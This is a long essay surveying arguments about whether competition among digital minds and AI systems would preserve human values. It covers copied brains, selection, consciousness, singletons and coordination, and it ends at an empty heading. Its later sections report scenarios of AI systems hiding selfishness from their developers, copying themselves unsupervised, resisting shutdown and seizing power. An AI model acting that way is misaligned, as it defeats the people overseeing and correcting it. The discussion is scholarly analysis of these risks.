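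The probes must also keep the goal of creating good lives through billions of years of copying. Animals accumulate mutations, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of its instructions, and each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A majority vote on a bit fails only if at least two copies have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. More copies or better codes would reduce that further. Error correction protects the instructions from accidental changes but doesn't ensure that they are good, and Shulman treated the choice of instructions as a separate problem.

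In a comment, Hanson largely accepted the reply. He agreed that someone who controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind to matter. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

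Hanson also referred him to the 2008 chapter, which already contained a milder version of the idea. Hanson writes there that colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources behind. Competition selects only weakly against this habit. Its effects could still be enormous, because the few who stay could fill an otherwise abandoned region with life. He expects that even a moderately developed oasis would take too many resources to conquer. The character of settled space would then depend mainly on which early colonists chose to leave someone behind.

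Neither of them shows that people with humane values would get a place at the frontier. Shulman noted that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe owned entirely by the Eudaimonians. By the same arithmetic, a civilisation that launches one probe in a thousand can expect about a thousandth of the territory. The plan also assumes that a probe only has to carry instructions to do good later. Carlsmith considers the possible failure of strategy-stealing a deeper threat to good values than wasteful conflict is.

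### Fanatics, caution and error

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, published a detailed argument that even a win for patient owners would be no reason for confidence in a good future. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) reduces Christiano's case to three premises and disputes each of them. The premises are that longtermists, the people who care most about the far future, will have disproportionate influence over it; that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's; and that if both are true, the future will be good.

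Crawford tests the first two with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

*dx*ᵢ/*dt* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population in group *i*, *f*ᵢ is how fast that group spreads, and *f̄* is the average rate across the population. A group gains share when it spreads faster than average.

The model supports Christiano when there are only two groups. If longtermists who share his values start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, they make up 10% within five years and 60% within ten. At a rate of 1.1, they would need about 17 years to reach 5%, although Crawford's text gives seven.

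The result changes when Crawford adds a group of fanatics, who also care strongly about the far future but want something Christiano would find appalling. He mentions Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists, among others. In his example, the fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The longtermists who share Christiano's values grow to just over 20% of the population and then decline. When they peak, the fanatics are already about half the population.

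The example shows only that this could happen, because Crawford chose the rates to illustrate the point. He concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than its rivals forever. In another example, ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5% of the population. They take turns spreading at a rate of 2, then drop back to 0.8. Longtermists start with only 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, yet they come to outnumber the fanatics, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster.

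Crawford considers two reasons to expect Christiano's allies to do better. Impartial concern for others may have a wider natural appeal than fanaticism, and the people who hold it may be closer to the forefront of technology. He replies that fanatical movements have spread rapidly in times of fear and crisis, and that they could acquire the same technology and use it with fewer scruples. People with good judgement who are willing to compromise may also have more influence per head, but so may people willing to seize power and silence opponents. He thinks there is no principled way to put probabilities on any of this, and he doesn't predict that fanatics will win.

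That is a serious objection to the claim that people's long-term values are mostly decent. Christiano's sample of academics and intellectuals can't settle it, and his guess that a bargain would reduce the future's value by only a factor of ten assumes that the fanatics would bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay on the same issue, compares a mostly great future to a small and distant island. One way to reach it would be for people to converge on an accurate view of ethics and be motivated to act on it. Christiano's optimism requires either that a mostly great future be an easier target than that or that people be better at reaching it.

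The objection is much weaker against the claim that owners' values will direct the economy, because fanatical owners have values too. If a sect used mindless workers to cover the solar system with temples, human purposes would still decide how all the output was used. For anyone who worries mainly about growth for its own sake, that outcome, though grim, would support Christiano's view.

Crawford also disputes the link between patience and influence. People who care about the far future have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they take large stakes seriously, know they can't predict the consequences, and suspect that their own values might change on reflection. Someone with short-term aims has fewer such worries and may still reshape the world. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have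 had large long-term effects whatever its motive.

This is true, but caution about drastic action needn't stop anyone from saving. An owner who would never dare to write a permanent constitution for the human race can still let her investments compound for 300 years. Crawford's point matters most when somebody rash ends the contest early, by seizing power or starting a war, and Christiano had already allowed that a shortsighted rival could win irreversibly. The patience argument therefore holds for long periods of peaceful accumulation if property stays secure, which is a large assumption about centuries in which machines do all the work.

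The remaining premise is that if the right people gained control, the future would be good. Crawford replies that they could still fail to give advanced AI their values, or could succeed and later wish they had chosen different ones. The first failure would undermine their control of the future as well as its goodness. Owners can ignore what their workers are like only if the software that makes the decisions pursues the owners' goals. A program can check invoices without having goals of its own, but one that manages a fortune for 300 years must keep pursuing its owner's goals long after she has stopped checking its work.

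## The case that efficient minds would carry something of value

If software stopped pursuing its owners' goals, or outcompeted its owners, human values would no longer direct the economy. The economy might still contain something worthwhile, because the minds running it could enjoy their lives or care about things that people also value.

A digital worker could have a good life without human values, or serve a human value without having a life that matters. One might be blissfully happy while wanting only to factorise large numbers. Another might feel nothing and still carry out a dead woman's plan to build a thousand concert halls.

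### Hanson's economy of copied people

In his 1994 article, Hanson supposed that intelligent machines might be so hard to design that engineers would learn to copy human brains first. The first software able to replace people in most jobs would then consist of copied people, who would start out with human values as well as the memories, friendships and fears of the originals.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) turns this idea into a book-length forecast. He calls emulations "ems" and expects them to displace humans in most jobs, perhaps within a century. The world economy might then double every few weeks.

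Copying would push wages down to little more than the cost of hardware, and the workforce would consist of copies of very few people. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of the one person willing to work for the lowest wage. Hanson thought if uploading was expensive or hardware was very cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

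These workers would be poor but would not live in squalor. In his review of the book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander explains that a virtual penthouse or feast would cost them almost nothing. They would never go hungry or find cockroaches in the kitchen, and their main shortage would be time.

Some leisure would survive because employers would benefit from having rested workers. Hanson estimates in the book that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance for each minute of work and recover about 1% for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day to maintain performance.

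Copying also makes stranger arrangements possible. An employer could give one em a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work them for 24 hours and then delete them. Each copy would start work in an excellent mood, remembering a life of constant holiday, yet 99.9% of the firm's ems would be working at any moment. It is hard to say whether these are good lives. Each copy has only one hard day after years of remembered holiday, but in a year the ems actually live through 365 days of holiday and 365,000 days of work.

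### Which people get copied

Few productive people today would accept such a life, but Hanson expects typical values to change because copying is so selective. Capable people who will work for very little and who "value life even when life is hard" would make the most copies. Investors would speed this up by looking for borrowers with the most extreme and pliable values, since those borrowers would be most likely to repay.

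Hanson expects selection, over many rounds of copying, to favour whatever earns a family of copies the highest long-term return. Ems who are shy about copying would become a smaller share of the population, as would those who make too many copies because they enjoy the company. Selection would therefore remove what he calls "frills", meaning spending that doesn't add enough to productivity, but it would not make ems as poor as possible. A concert that costs ten units would survive if it raised the listener's output by twelve, but not if it raised it by eight.

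Hanson also expects selection to favour ems who regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. He thinks the wish to have children might be the hardest to change, although children would be a poor investment when an employer could copy a trained adult. Bostrom lists parenting among the pursuits that give human life its meaning.

Hanson does not regard any of this as a disaster. He asks readers to look at the ems' world from the ems' point of view before rejecting it, and compares the change to the one from foraging to farming. Alexander concedes that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to object to workers who are really happy to work 18 hours a day. But he argues that people value more than contentment, and points out that the society in *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment.

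Alexander is more worried about altered ems. Hanson suggests that many productive ems might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander adds that ems could take stimulants permanently, since they have no bodies to suffer the side effects, and that someone could directly control their brains' reward centres. An employer with that control could produce workers who never want to think about anything except the current task. He sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one in which algorithms trade only with each other.

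In 1994, Hanson suspected that human values were varied enough to meet employers' needs without drugs or torture. This is somewhat reassuring about the first ems but much less so about later ones, because Hanson's own account of selection implies that a tweak will spread if it makes a willing worker even slightly more productive.

The period would also be short. Slate Star Codex reports that Hanson expects it to last one or two calendar years, which would feel like millennia to ems running far faster than people. It would end when someone built human-level artificial intelligence that was cheap enough to compete, or learned to modify brains substantially, for example by merging copies or splitting off parts of a mind. Hanson finds it particularly hard to predict what would come next.

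It may never begin. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that veteran AI researchers typically told him their field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries in total, leaving plenty of time for emulation to arrive first. Alexander objected that engineers usually invent a new mechanism before they can copy a biological one, as with cars and aeroplanes. AI systems that don't rely on brain scans are now in wide commercial use, while nobody has emulated a human brain, so Hanson's order of events looks much less likely than it did in 2016.

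### Values that competition might recreate

If the first digital workers are not copies of people, any human values they have must come from somewhere else. Millidge suggests that competition might produce some of those values. He imagines a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs, which he calls "AI polytheism", and asks whether the pressure to survive would turn them all into identical fitness-maximisers.

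He starts with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be the best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common. As a species spreads, its rivals benefit more from specialising in countering it, which leaves room for others with different strengths.

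Plankton diversity is good evidence that competition need not produce uniformity. But it doesn't show that competition produces minds with traits humans value, such as a sense of humour, so Millidge also needs an argument about values.

He argues that people got their values from competition in the first place. Alexander credits spare resources with protecting what people care about, but Millidge thinks that spare resources mostly allow aimless drift. He groups the basic drives that people share with many other animals by what they are useful for:

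- Affection, friendship and love help animals to find allies and keep them.
- Play and curiosity lead them to explore and learn.
- Anger and envy make them punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone, but it is vulnerable to members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. It therefore needs ways to detect and punish cheats. Working out the best response to each case would take too much thought, so members rely on simple rules, such as a ban on stealing. Each generation refines these rules and teaches them to the next, until the culture has abstract ideals such as justice, duty and kindness.

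Two minds working on a job each earn 3 units if both cooperate and 1 unit if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 units and the other earns nothing. If they will never meet again, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Suppose that after each job there is a 90% chance that they will work together again, and that neither will cooperate again after a betrayal. If both always cooperate, each earns 30 units on average. One who cheats on the first job earns 5 units for it and 1 for each later job, for an average total of 14. If the chance of meeting again is only 20%, cheating earns more on average, at 5.25 units compared with 3.75 for cooperating.

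Millidge thinks humanlike values require six conditions. Agents must deal with each other repeatedly, remember those dealings and have reputations. They must also have roughly equal power, gain from working together and communicate well. There must be some risk of cheating, or they would not need values that guard against it. Finally, they must lack the computing power to calculate the best move every time, because an agent that could do this would have no use for general rules.

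Equality of power may matter less than it seems. Millidge points out that an AI can be stronger than any other and still be weaker than all the others combined. If one AI has 30% of all power and 70 others have 1% each, it is 30 times as strong as any of them, but they can still defeat it together.

The other conditions could easily fail. AIs might read each other's code and internal states so well that nobody could cheat. They might merge instead of trading, or have so much computing power that they never need a rule of thumb. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers also have much less to trade than two people with many interests.

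Some of these failures would come from AIs cooperating too well. Anger at cheats has no function if nobody can cheat. Millidge allows that many human values might disappear in such a world, though he adds that this might be good. He also expects that closely linked AIs could form vast "super-minds" with highly specialised parts. A specialised part might have little need for curiosity or friends, just as a liver cell doesn't have to do most of what a free-living bacterium does.

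Millidge hopes that a super-mind would have to offer values with broad appeal to attract members. A commenter on the talk doubted this. Suppose a mind that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and a mind that wants staples has 1%. They can merge into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both may gain from the merger, even though neither adopts the other's values.

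### How arbitrary human values are

Other commenters disputed the claim that competition would lead back to recognisably human drives. One argued that evolution could have found several ways to get humans to make more humans. Tool-using omnivores might have ended up with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Both legs are good for walking, so we can infer little about a leg's design from its function.

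How far this counts against Millidge depends on how much of a value's detail must survive for the value to count as preserved. Another commenter described affection as a spectrum, from an animal that associates certain companions with food to one that seeks them out, grooms them, feels better when they are near and tries to help them, within limits set by its culture. Competition might often produce something at the simple end, but people who hope that love will survive usually mean something much closer to the other end.

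Another objection is that an AI could cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation benefits it, rather than because it cares about its partner. The profit-seeking minds in the example above can each earn their 30 units without any affection for each other.

Millidge treats many human values as habits that save people from repeating such calculations. One commenter replied that such learned habits are fragile. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI that had learned to be friendly because it was useful might likewise betray its friends when betrayal was to its advantage. The commenter would count it as a real friend only if it valued friendship for its own sake.

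This is the most damaging objection to the idea that competition preserves human values, because it would apply even if all of Millidge's conditions held. Trade, promises and coalitions might all survive even if nobody cared about anybody. Another commenter pointed out that a world containing only corporations would be dead, even though corporations already have reputations and keep agreements.

People might also be left out of the cooperation. Humans became kind mostly towards others of similar power, and another commenter noted that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge suggests linking human brains directly to AI systems so that people could take part, but he says his ideas about what to do are preliminary. In a reply that appears to be his, he accepts that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness, though it can, and he thinks it did in the human case.

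The human case is also a biased sample. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 interview with the research group Forethought, Carlsmith imagines small fish creating middle-sized fish, which could then create big fish that eat them. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced them and still have good reason to stop it before it produces the big fish.

### Art and play as display

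Competition might also preserve art and play as ways of showing off. An extravagant tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can bear, so it is a reliable sign of fitness to a peahen. People may dance, joke and give parties partly for similar reasons. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors did apparently useless things too, so modern comfort alone does not explain these habits. If future minds still needed to prove their abilities, the most capable might keep writing poetry to do so.

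One of Bostrom's three reasons for doubt is that many displays in nature help attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves have no mates.

Efficient minds may also have cheaper ways to prove what they can do. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than a Rolex, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. Suppose a mind gains 50 units if others trust it. Throwing a lavish party costs a capable mind 30 units and an incapable one 70, so only the capable mind gains by throwing one, and it nets 20 units. If an honest audit costs 2 units, the capable mind nets 48 and doesn't need the party. The close monitoring that Millidge expects between AIs would make such audits easier.

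Even where displays survive, they may not be worth having. At Kwakiutl ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Gang violence can also be a display of toughness. Bostrom asks whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

The point about auditing is the most general of the three because it applies to displays for employers and allies as well as mates, and to beautiful displays as much as ugly ones. Its weakness is that some abilities are hard to inspect without seeing them used. For example, a mind may have to write an original joke to prove that it can, though an audience that wants only proof has no reason to ask for a second one.

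### Whether consciousness can be removed at a saving

A worker without friendship or art might still have a life that matters if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Bostrom uses mindless outsourcers to show what could happen if efficient workers were not conscious. Carlsmith explains why it is so hard to tell whether they would be.

He thinks digital minds can probably be conscious in principle. He imagines a person who discovers that her brain is a computer made of gold. A silver computer running exactly the same algorithm would behave just as she does. It would also report being conscious through the same process of introspection, which never checks for gold. If she is conscious, it seems strange to deny that the silver version is too.

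A human brain may not be a computer in this sense. Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons one at a time with artificial parts, but Carlsmith warns that physics might not allow it. A brain's parts have come to depend on each other's exact properties, so even replacing ATP, the molecule that powers cells, might require redesigning the whole system. He does not conclude that only biological minds can be conscious, and thinks people are far too eager to do so.

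The gold-brain argument supports Hanson's view more than Millidge's, because an em is meant to reproduce the workings of a conscious original, while software designed from scratch would work differently. Carlsmith compares building such software to building a birdlike machine without understanding flight or being able to test for it. The machine may have wings and flap them, but it probably won't fly.

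Training pushes AIs to solve many of the problems that brains evolved to solve. If consciousness helps a mind keep track of itself and its surroundings, capable AIs may need it too. But Carlsmith sees much weaker reason to expect AIs to develop consciousness if it is only one of many solutions, or if it is a spandrel, a by-product with no function of its own.

If a job can't be done without consciousness, the workers who do it will be conscious. But consciousness might be useful for the job without being necessary. If a conscious design then does the job for 100 units and an unconscious one does it for 99, strong enough competition will eventually replace the conscious design with the unconscious one.

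An unavoidable by-product of useful work could be more likely to survive than a useful feature with a more efficient substitute. The sound of a heartbeat doesn't help pump blood, but if pumping always makes that sound, no designer could save energy by removing it. Consciousness might accompany some kinds of thinking in the same way. Its survival therefore depends on whether a designer can get the same output with fewer resources by leaving it out, and nobody knows how to test that.

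Consciousness may not be a single thing that could be removed from a digital worker. On one view that Carlsmith takes seriously, consciousness resembles life, a concept with borderline cases and no hidden ingredient. Someone who knew every physical fact about a digital worker would then have nothing more to discover about whether it was conscious, and would have to decide which of its features mattered. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the most comfortable position for a scientific view of the world, but he finds it almost impossible to believe about himself.

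He is more confident that the winners of a long competition would be clever. Minds that spread through the universe would need superhuman intelligence and a deep understanding of how the universe works, whereas locusts and cancers are too short-sighted to build spaceships. The winners' machinery would be intricate, even if it was grey.

Efficient minds might still lack good values, even if there are moral truths that a clever mind would discover. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a branch of mathematics in which wrong beliefs make a mind more powerful. Strong enough selection for power would produce minds that were brilliant at everything else but mistaken about that branch, or wilfully blind to it. If acting on moral truth put a mind at any competitive disadvantage, selection could weaken the motive to act on it in the same way.

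### How good or bad the workers' lives could be

If efficient workers are conscious, their experiences could make up most of all experience. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. One of the largest AI training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take one brain more than 10,000 years at that rate. He offers this comparison only as a loose indication of scale, since nobody knows whether any of that computing involved experience.

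The most productive arrangement could involve a great deal of suffering for digital workers, and people might not notice. Carlsmith expects people to care more about AIs with charming personalities than about systems that handle data out of sight, much as they care more about dogs than chickens. The cheapest digital workers are likely to be out of sight.

If efficient minds need far fewer resources than humanlike ones, their total welfare or suffering could be much larger. Suppose a humanlike mind needs 1,000 units of energy and an efficient mind needs one. The same energy can then support one humanlike mind or 1,000 efficient ones. If each efficient mind has a thousandth of the humanlike mind's welfare, the total is the same. If each has a tenth, the total is 100 times as large. Likewise, if each suffered a tenth as much as a person can, their total suffering would be 100 times what one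 person can suffer.

Efficient minds could also be much easier to satisfy than people. Designers might give them preferences that take no resources to fulfil, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, these minds would do extremely well on almost no resources, but if it consists of pleasant experience, they might gain nothing, because their wish can be fulfilled without their feeling anything.

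Competition would give employers little reason to provide pleasure that didn't increase output. But pleasure can make workers try harder, and Alexander imagines employers using the reward centres of ems to do this. Such workers might be ecstatic, but only while ecstasy remained the cheapest way to motivate them. Employers would replace them once a design could work equally hard without any reward.

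An owner who cared about happiness would have a reason to keep efficient minds if they were happy. She could decide that they were the best use of her wealth even if they didn't resemble her at all, and Carlsmith, for one, does not want to freeze human nature or morality in its present form. The economy would still serve her values, although few of the minds that benefited would share them.

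## The case that only common rules could keep human values in place

An owner can support happy minds, humanlike or not, only while she still has her wealth and cares about them. Bostrom doubts that a free market would reliably preserve either the wealth or the concern. He thinks eudaemonic agents, those that keep pursuits such as love, art and play, might need rules that also bind their competitors.

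### Three gaps in the market

People can decide for themselves how much to save, so governments don't need to tax investment to make them enjoy some of their money now. People might likewise decide how much of a digital economy to leave to efficient workers and how much to spend on things they value. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that leaving this choice to individuals would work.

Eudaemonic agents might lose their property. Powerful fitness-maximisers could seize it in a coup, take it in a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents could also steal from fitness-maximisers, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain more overall. Even if courts protected all existing property, most of the universe would still have no owner, and fitness-maximisers could settle it first.

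The values of eudaemonic agents might also change. To preserve them, the agents would have to live forever without changing their minds, have descendants who almost all shared their preferences, or gain enough converts to make up for every loss. If 1% of the remaining eudaemonic agents in each generation came to care only about growth, and nobody changed in the other direction, 37% of their original share would be left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

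Shulman relied on exact copying for his probes. Exact copying prevents errors in a file, but a mind can also change when it learns something or installs a new ability. Bostrom suggests that an upload could copy itself before any such change and give the copy the power to undo the change. The copy might then have to judge a mind much smarter than itself.

His third reason is the free-rider problem, which also limits charity. Suppose a million people each value the long-term survival of eudaemonic agents at 10 units, and a fund of a million units would secure it. If a contribution of one unit secures only a millionth of the result, it brings the contributor just 0.00001 units of benefit, so she keeps her unit. A law that made everyone pay one unit would leave each of them nine units better off by their own standards.

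### Changing which minds prosper

The most direct remedy would be to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising at all. Checking each copy would stop accidental mutations, but Bostrom is more worried about unpredictable changes, such as those from combining modules from different minds, enhancing an ability, or growing up. Preventing those might require banning experiment, enhancement and social reorganisation, and he thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

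Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up all their leisure if they could. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would reserve prevention for clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Bostrom's preferred remedy accepts that such minds will exist but changes how well they do. Laws and institutions, like the natural environment, help determine which minds spread. A ban on outsourcing would protect minds that keep their own abilities, but it would waste a lot of output. He therefore suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds.

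Suppose an upload that outsources most of its thinking earns 100 units a year, and a eudaemonic upload, which does its own thinking, earns 80. If there are equal numbers of each, a tax of 10 units on each outsourcer pays for a subsidy of 10 to each eudaemonic upload, and they all end up with 90. Neither kind can then afford to copy itself faster than the other. If eudaemonic uploads outnumber outsourcers nine to one, a tax of 18 funds a subsidy of 2, and everyone has 82, which is still more than the 80 they would have if outsourcing were banned.

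The tax also discourages only the outsourcing that saves the least. A five-unit tax on each job will stop an upload from outsourcing a job to save three units, but not to save 50.

### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

A single country could adopt this policy, but it would give up some output. Suppose its economy grows by 3% a year and a neighbour without the policy grows by 4%. If they start equal, the neighbour's economy will be 2.6 times as large after one century and about 125 times as large after five. The tax stops selection between minds within the country, but selection between countries favours the neighbour. Bostrom thinks this second kind of selection might not take long, because uploads can reproduce so quickly.

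He concludes that only a singleton could keep the policy going, because it has no outside competitors to fall behind. It would also have to prevent any group inside it from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

Enforcement would be hardest in space, where Hanson expects police to lag behind colonists who ignore the rules. Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a desire to obey the basic laws and a duty to pass that desire on, and postponing wide settlement until this is reliable. He adds that checks could keep improving, so that the chance of a defection approaches zero.

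The chance of a defection in each generation would have to fall quickly. If it starts at one in 1,000 and halves with each generation, the total chance of a defection is below one in 500, however long settlement lasts. But if it falls to only one in 2,000 in the second generation, one in 3,000 in the third and so on, someone will almost certainly defect eventually, even though the chance per generation still approaches zero.

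Agents might end up with a singleton even if nobody planned one. A general war over resources could be won by one of the permanent alliances that Bostrom thinks might protect some eudaemonic agents, and mind-scanning might let recruits prove their commitment was real. The winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, but Bostrom calls this route a detour because its members would first have spent money on weapons, lost lives and trade, and risked someone using a doomsday weapon.

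### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi agrees that unrestrained competition could decide the future, but he considers two ways to prevent this without a world government. He calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise between the main powers would not count as evolutionary, even if it left them all somewhat dissatisfied. Neither would competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election.

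Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

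The example of farming shows that competition can change how almost everyone lives without anyone's consent. It is much weaker evidence that competition destroys what people care about, because farmers still loved their children and told jokes.

Countries today often seem free to ignore competitive pressure. Many restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi regards nuclear power as generally safer and thinks the restrictions hold back their economies. He suggests this freedom might not last, for two reasons. Population growth could eventually use up the surplus wealth that pays for costly choices. Technology also changes so quickly now that the best institutions for one period have little time to spread before the next begins. If progress slowed, competition would have time to spread them.

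### Three ways to stop the race

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Countries might gradually cede power to it, or one country might conquer the rest after its economy pulled ahead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure is generous, because a country that started at 15% and grew relative to everyone else by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 75%, though that might well be enough for conquest. A world government would also have to last, and no state has ever ruled the whole world.

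Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. The polluted lake in the reply to Alexander needed an arrangement like this.

Rival powers have a harder time reaching agreements because they hide information and can't easily bind themselves to a promise. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of some disputed land. The land makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more next year. Assadi suggests that each side could leave a large deposit with a third party and lose it if they broke the agreement, or that both could jointly build robots to enforce it.

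They would need to trust the robots' code. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software that seemed to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by reading each other's code. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident of this, since an AI may learn little more from a neural network's code than a person learns from a brain scan.

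The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors because they couldn't conquer it. Farmers could not displace the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands until ships could reach them. Distance might one day protect settlers in space similarly. Assadi puts Shulman's argument in this category because people who compete first and pursue their values later need to reach a point where they can stop competing without being overrun. They would also have to be willing to wait until then.

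### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination | no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

He doesn't supply numbers, but suppose someone gives a 60% chance that no lasting world government will form. If none does, they give a 70% chance that strong coordination will also fail, and if both are missing, a 50% chance that defence will not have a strong advantage. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%.

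This figure is only a lower bound because a world government might fail to control competition. It also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If competition would produce one in only 80% of such cases, the same estimates give about 17%. Competition might do less damage if it favoured values that people already held, or if human values put their holders at almost no disadvantage.

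The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AIs seize power, before competition has had its full effect. Assadi accounts for this by multiplying the result by the chance that neither happens. If that chance is 90%, a conditional probability of 21% becomes about 19%.

He concludes that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility. They do need to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, but they can be much less sure of any particular one. Someone who gives each condition a 78% chance of holding if the others have failed gets a bound of only about 1%.

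### Who does the selecting

Competition between AI developers might produce selfish machines long before anyone settles space. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection because they meet its minimal conditions: they differ from each other, new systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and he expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt agents that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

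Animals sometimes help each other, but mainly when they are related or can expect something in return. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold between people and AIs that far surpass them.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three. Puppies vary, they inherit traits from their parents, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way and stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks's argument needs blind selection, in which whatever is best at surviving and reproducing spreads. Boudry and Friederich think AI is much more like a domesticated animal, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and release.

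*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that users select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems the opposite of selfish or competitive.

But a system can be useful to one person and terrible for everyone else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that some breeders want vicious dogs, and that an army might select AIs for how well they kill. By their argument, the result depends on the breeders' aims, and competition can change those aims. Suppose a company's sales agent refuses to mislead customers, while a rival's agent is willing to mislead them and sells 10% more. The first company can keep its honest agent only if its owners can afford to lose the sales or its customers care enough about honesty to pay for it.

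Boudry and Friederich answer that ruthless markets can still make products safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers don't want to die, and nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy. They attribute these results to consumers' preferences, strict regulation, safety standards and liability laws. The examples are good counterexamples to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but most of those causes are common rules. Passengers also know they want safety and can switch airlines, whereas people who live near a careless AI company may not be its customers.

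Breeders can also misread an AI, which might hide its selfishness if it knew how they were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, and that natural selection could explain the trait only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing. However, if Christiano is right about saving first and spending later, an AI with almost any long-term goal might deceive its breeders, even if selection had never favoured selfishness. Boudry and Friederich recognise this argument but set it aside.

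Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. These systems would have gone feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Many generations of competition could produce machines that fight to survive and resist anyone who tries to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent machines might instead plan their own evolution, which would then not be blind. But people would no longer set the selection criteria, so human values would survive only if the machines chose to preserve them.

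People might also stop being selective about which AI systems they help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers AI systems that depend on people to restore them, and people who direct that help towards the systems that benefit them. Natural selection can work against this habit, so the behaviour that keeps AI aligned with human interests may disappear. If AIs continue to need people, a shrinking human population limits their growth, and under the paper's assumptions this stops them from driving people to extinction. If AIs can expand without human help, people may eventually die out.

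People could lose their influence without any of this breeding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a gradual, voluntary handover in which people give one task after another to AI systems that do it better. This could erode parts of life worth keeping, and competition might force the changes even if they didn't make people better off. Philosophers call this value erosion, a term Assadi credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

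### A power without rivals

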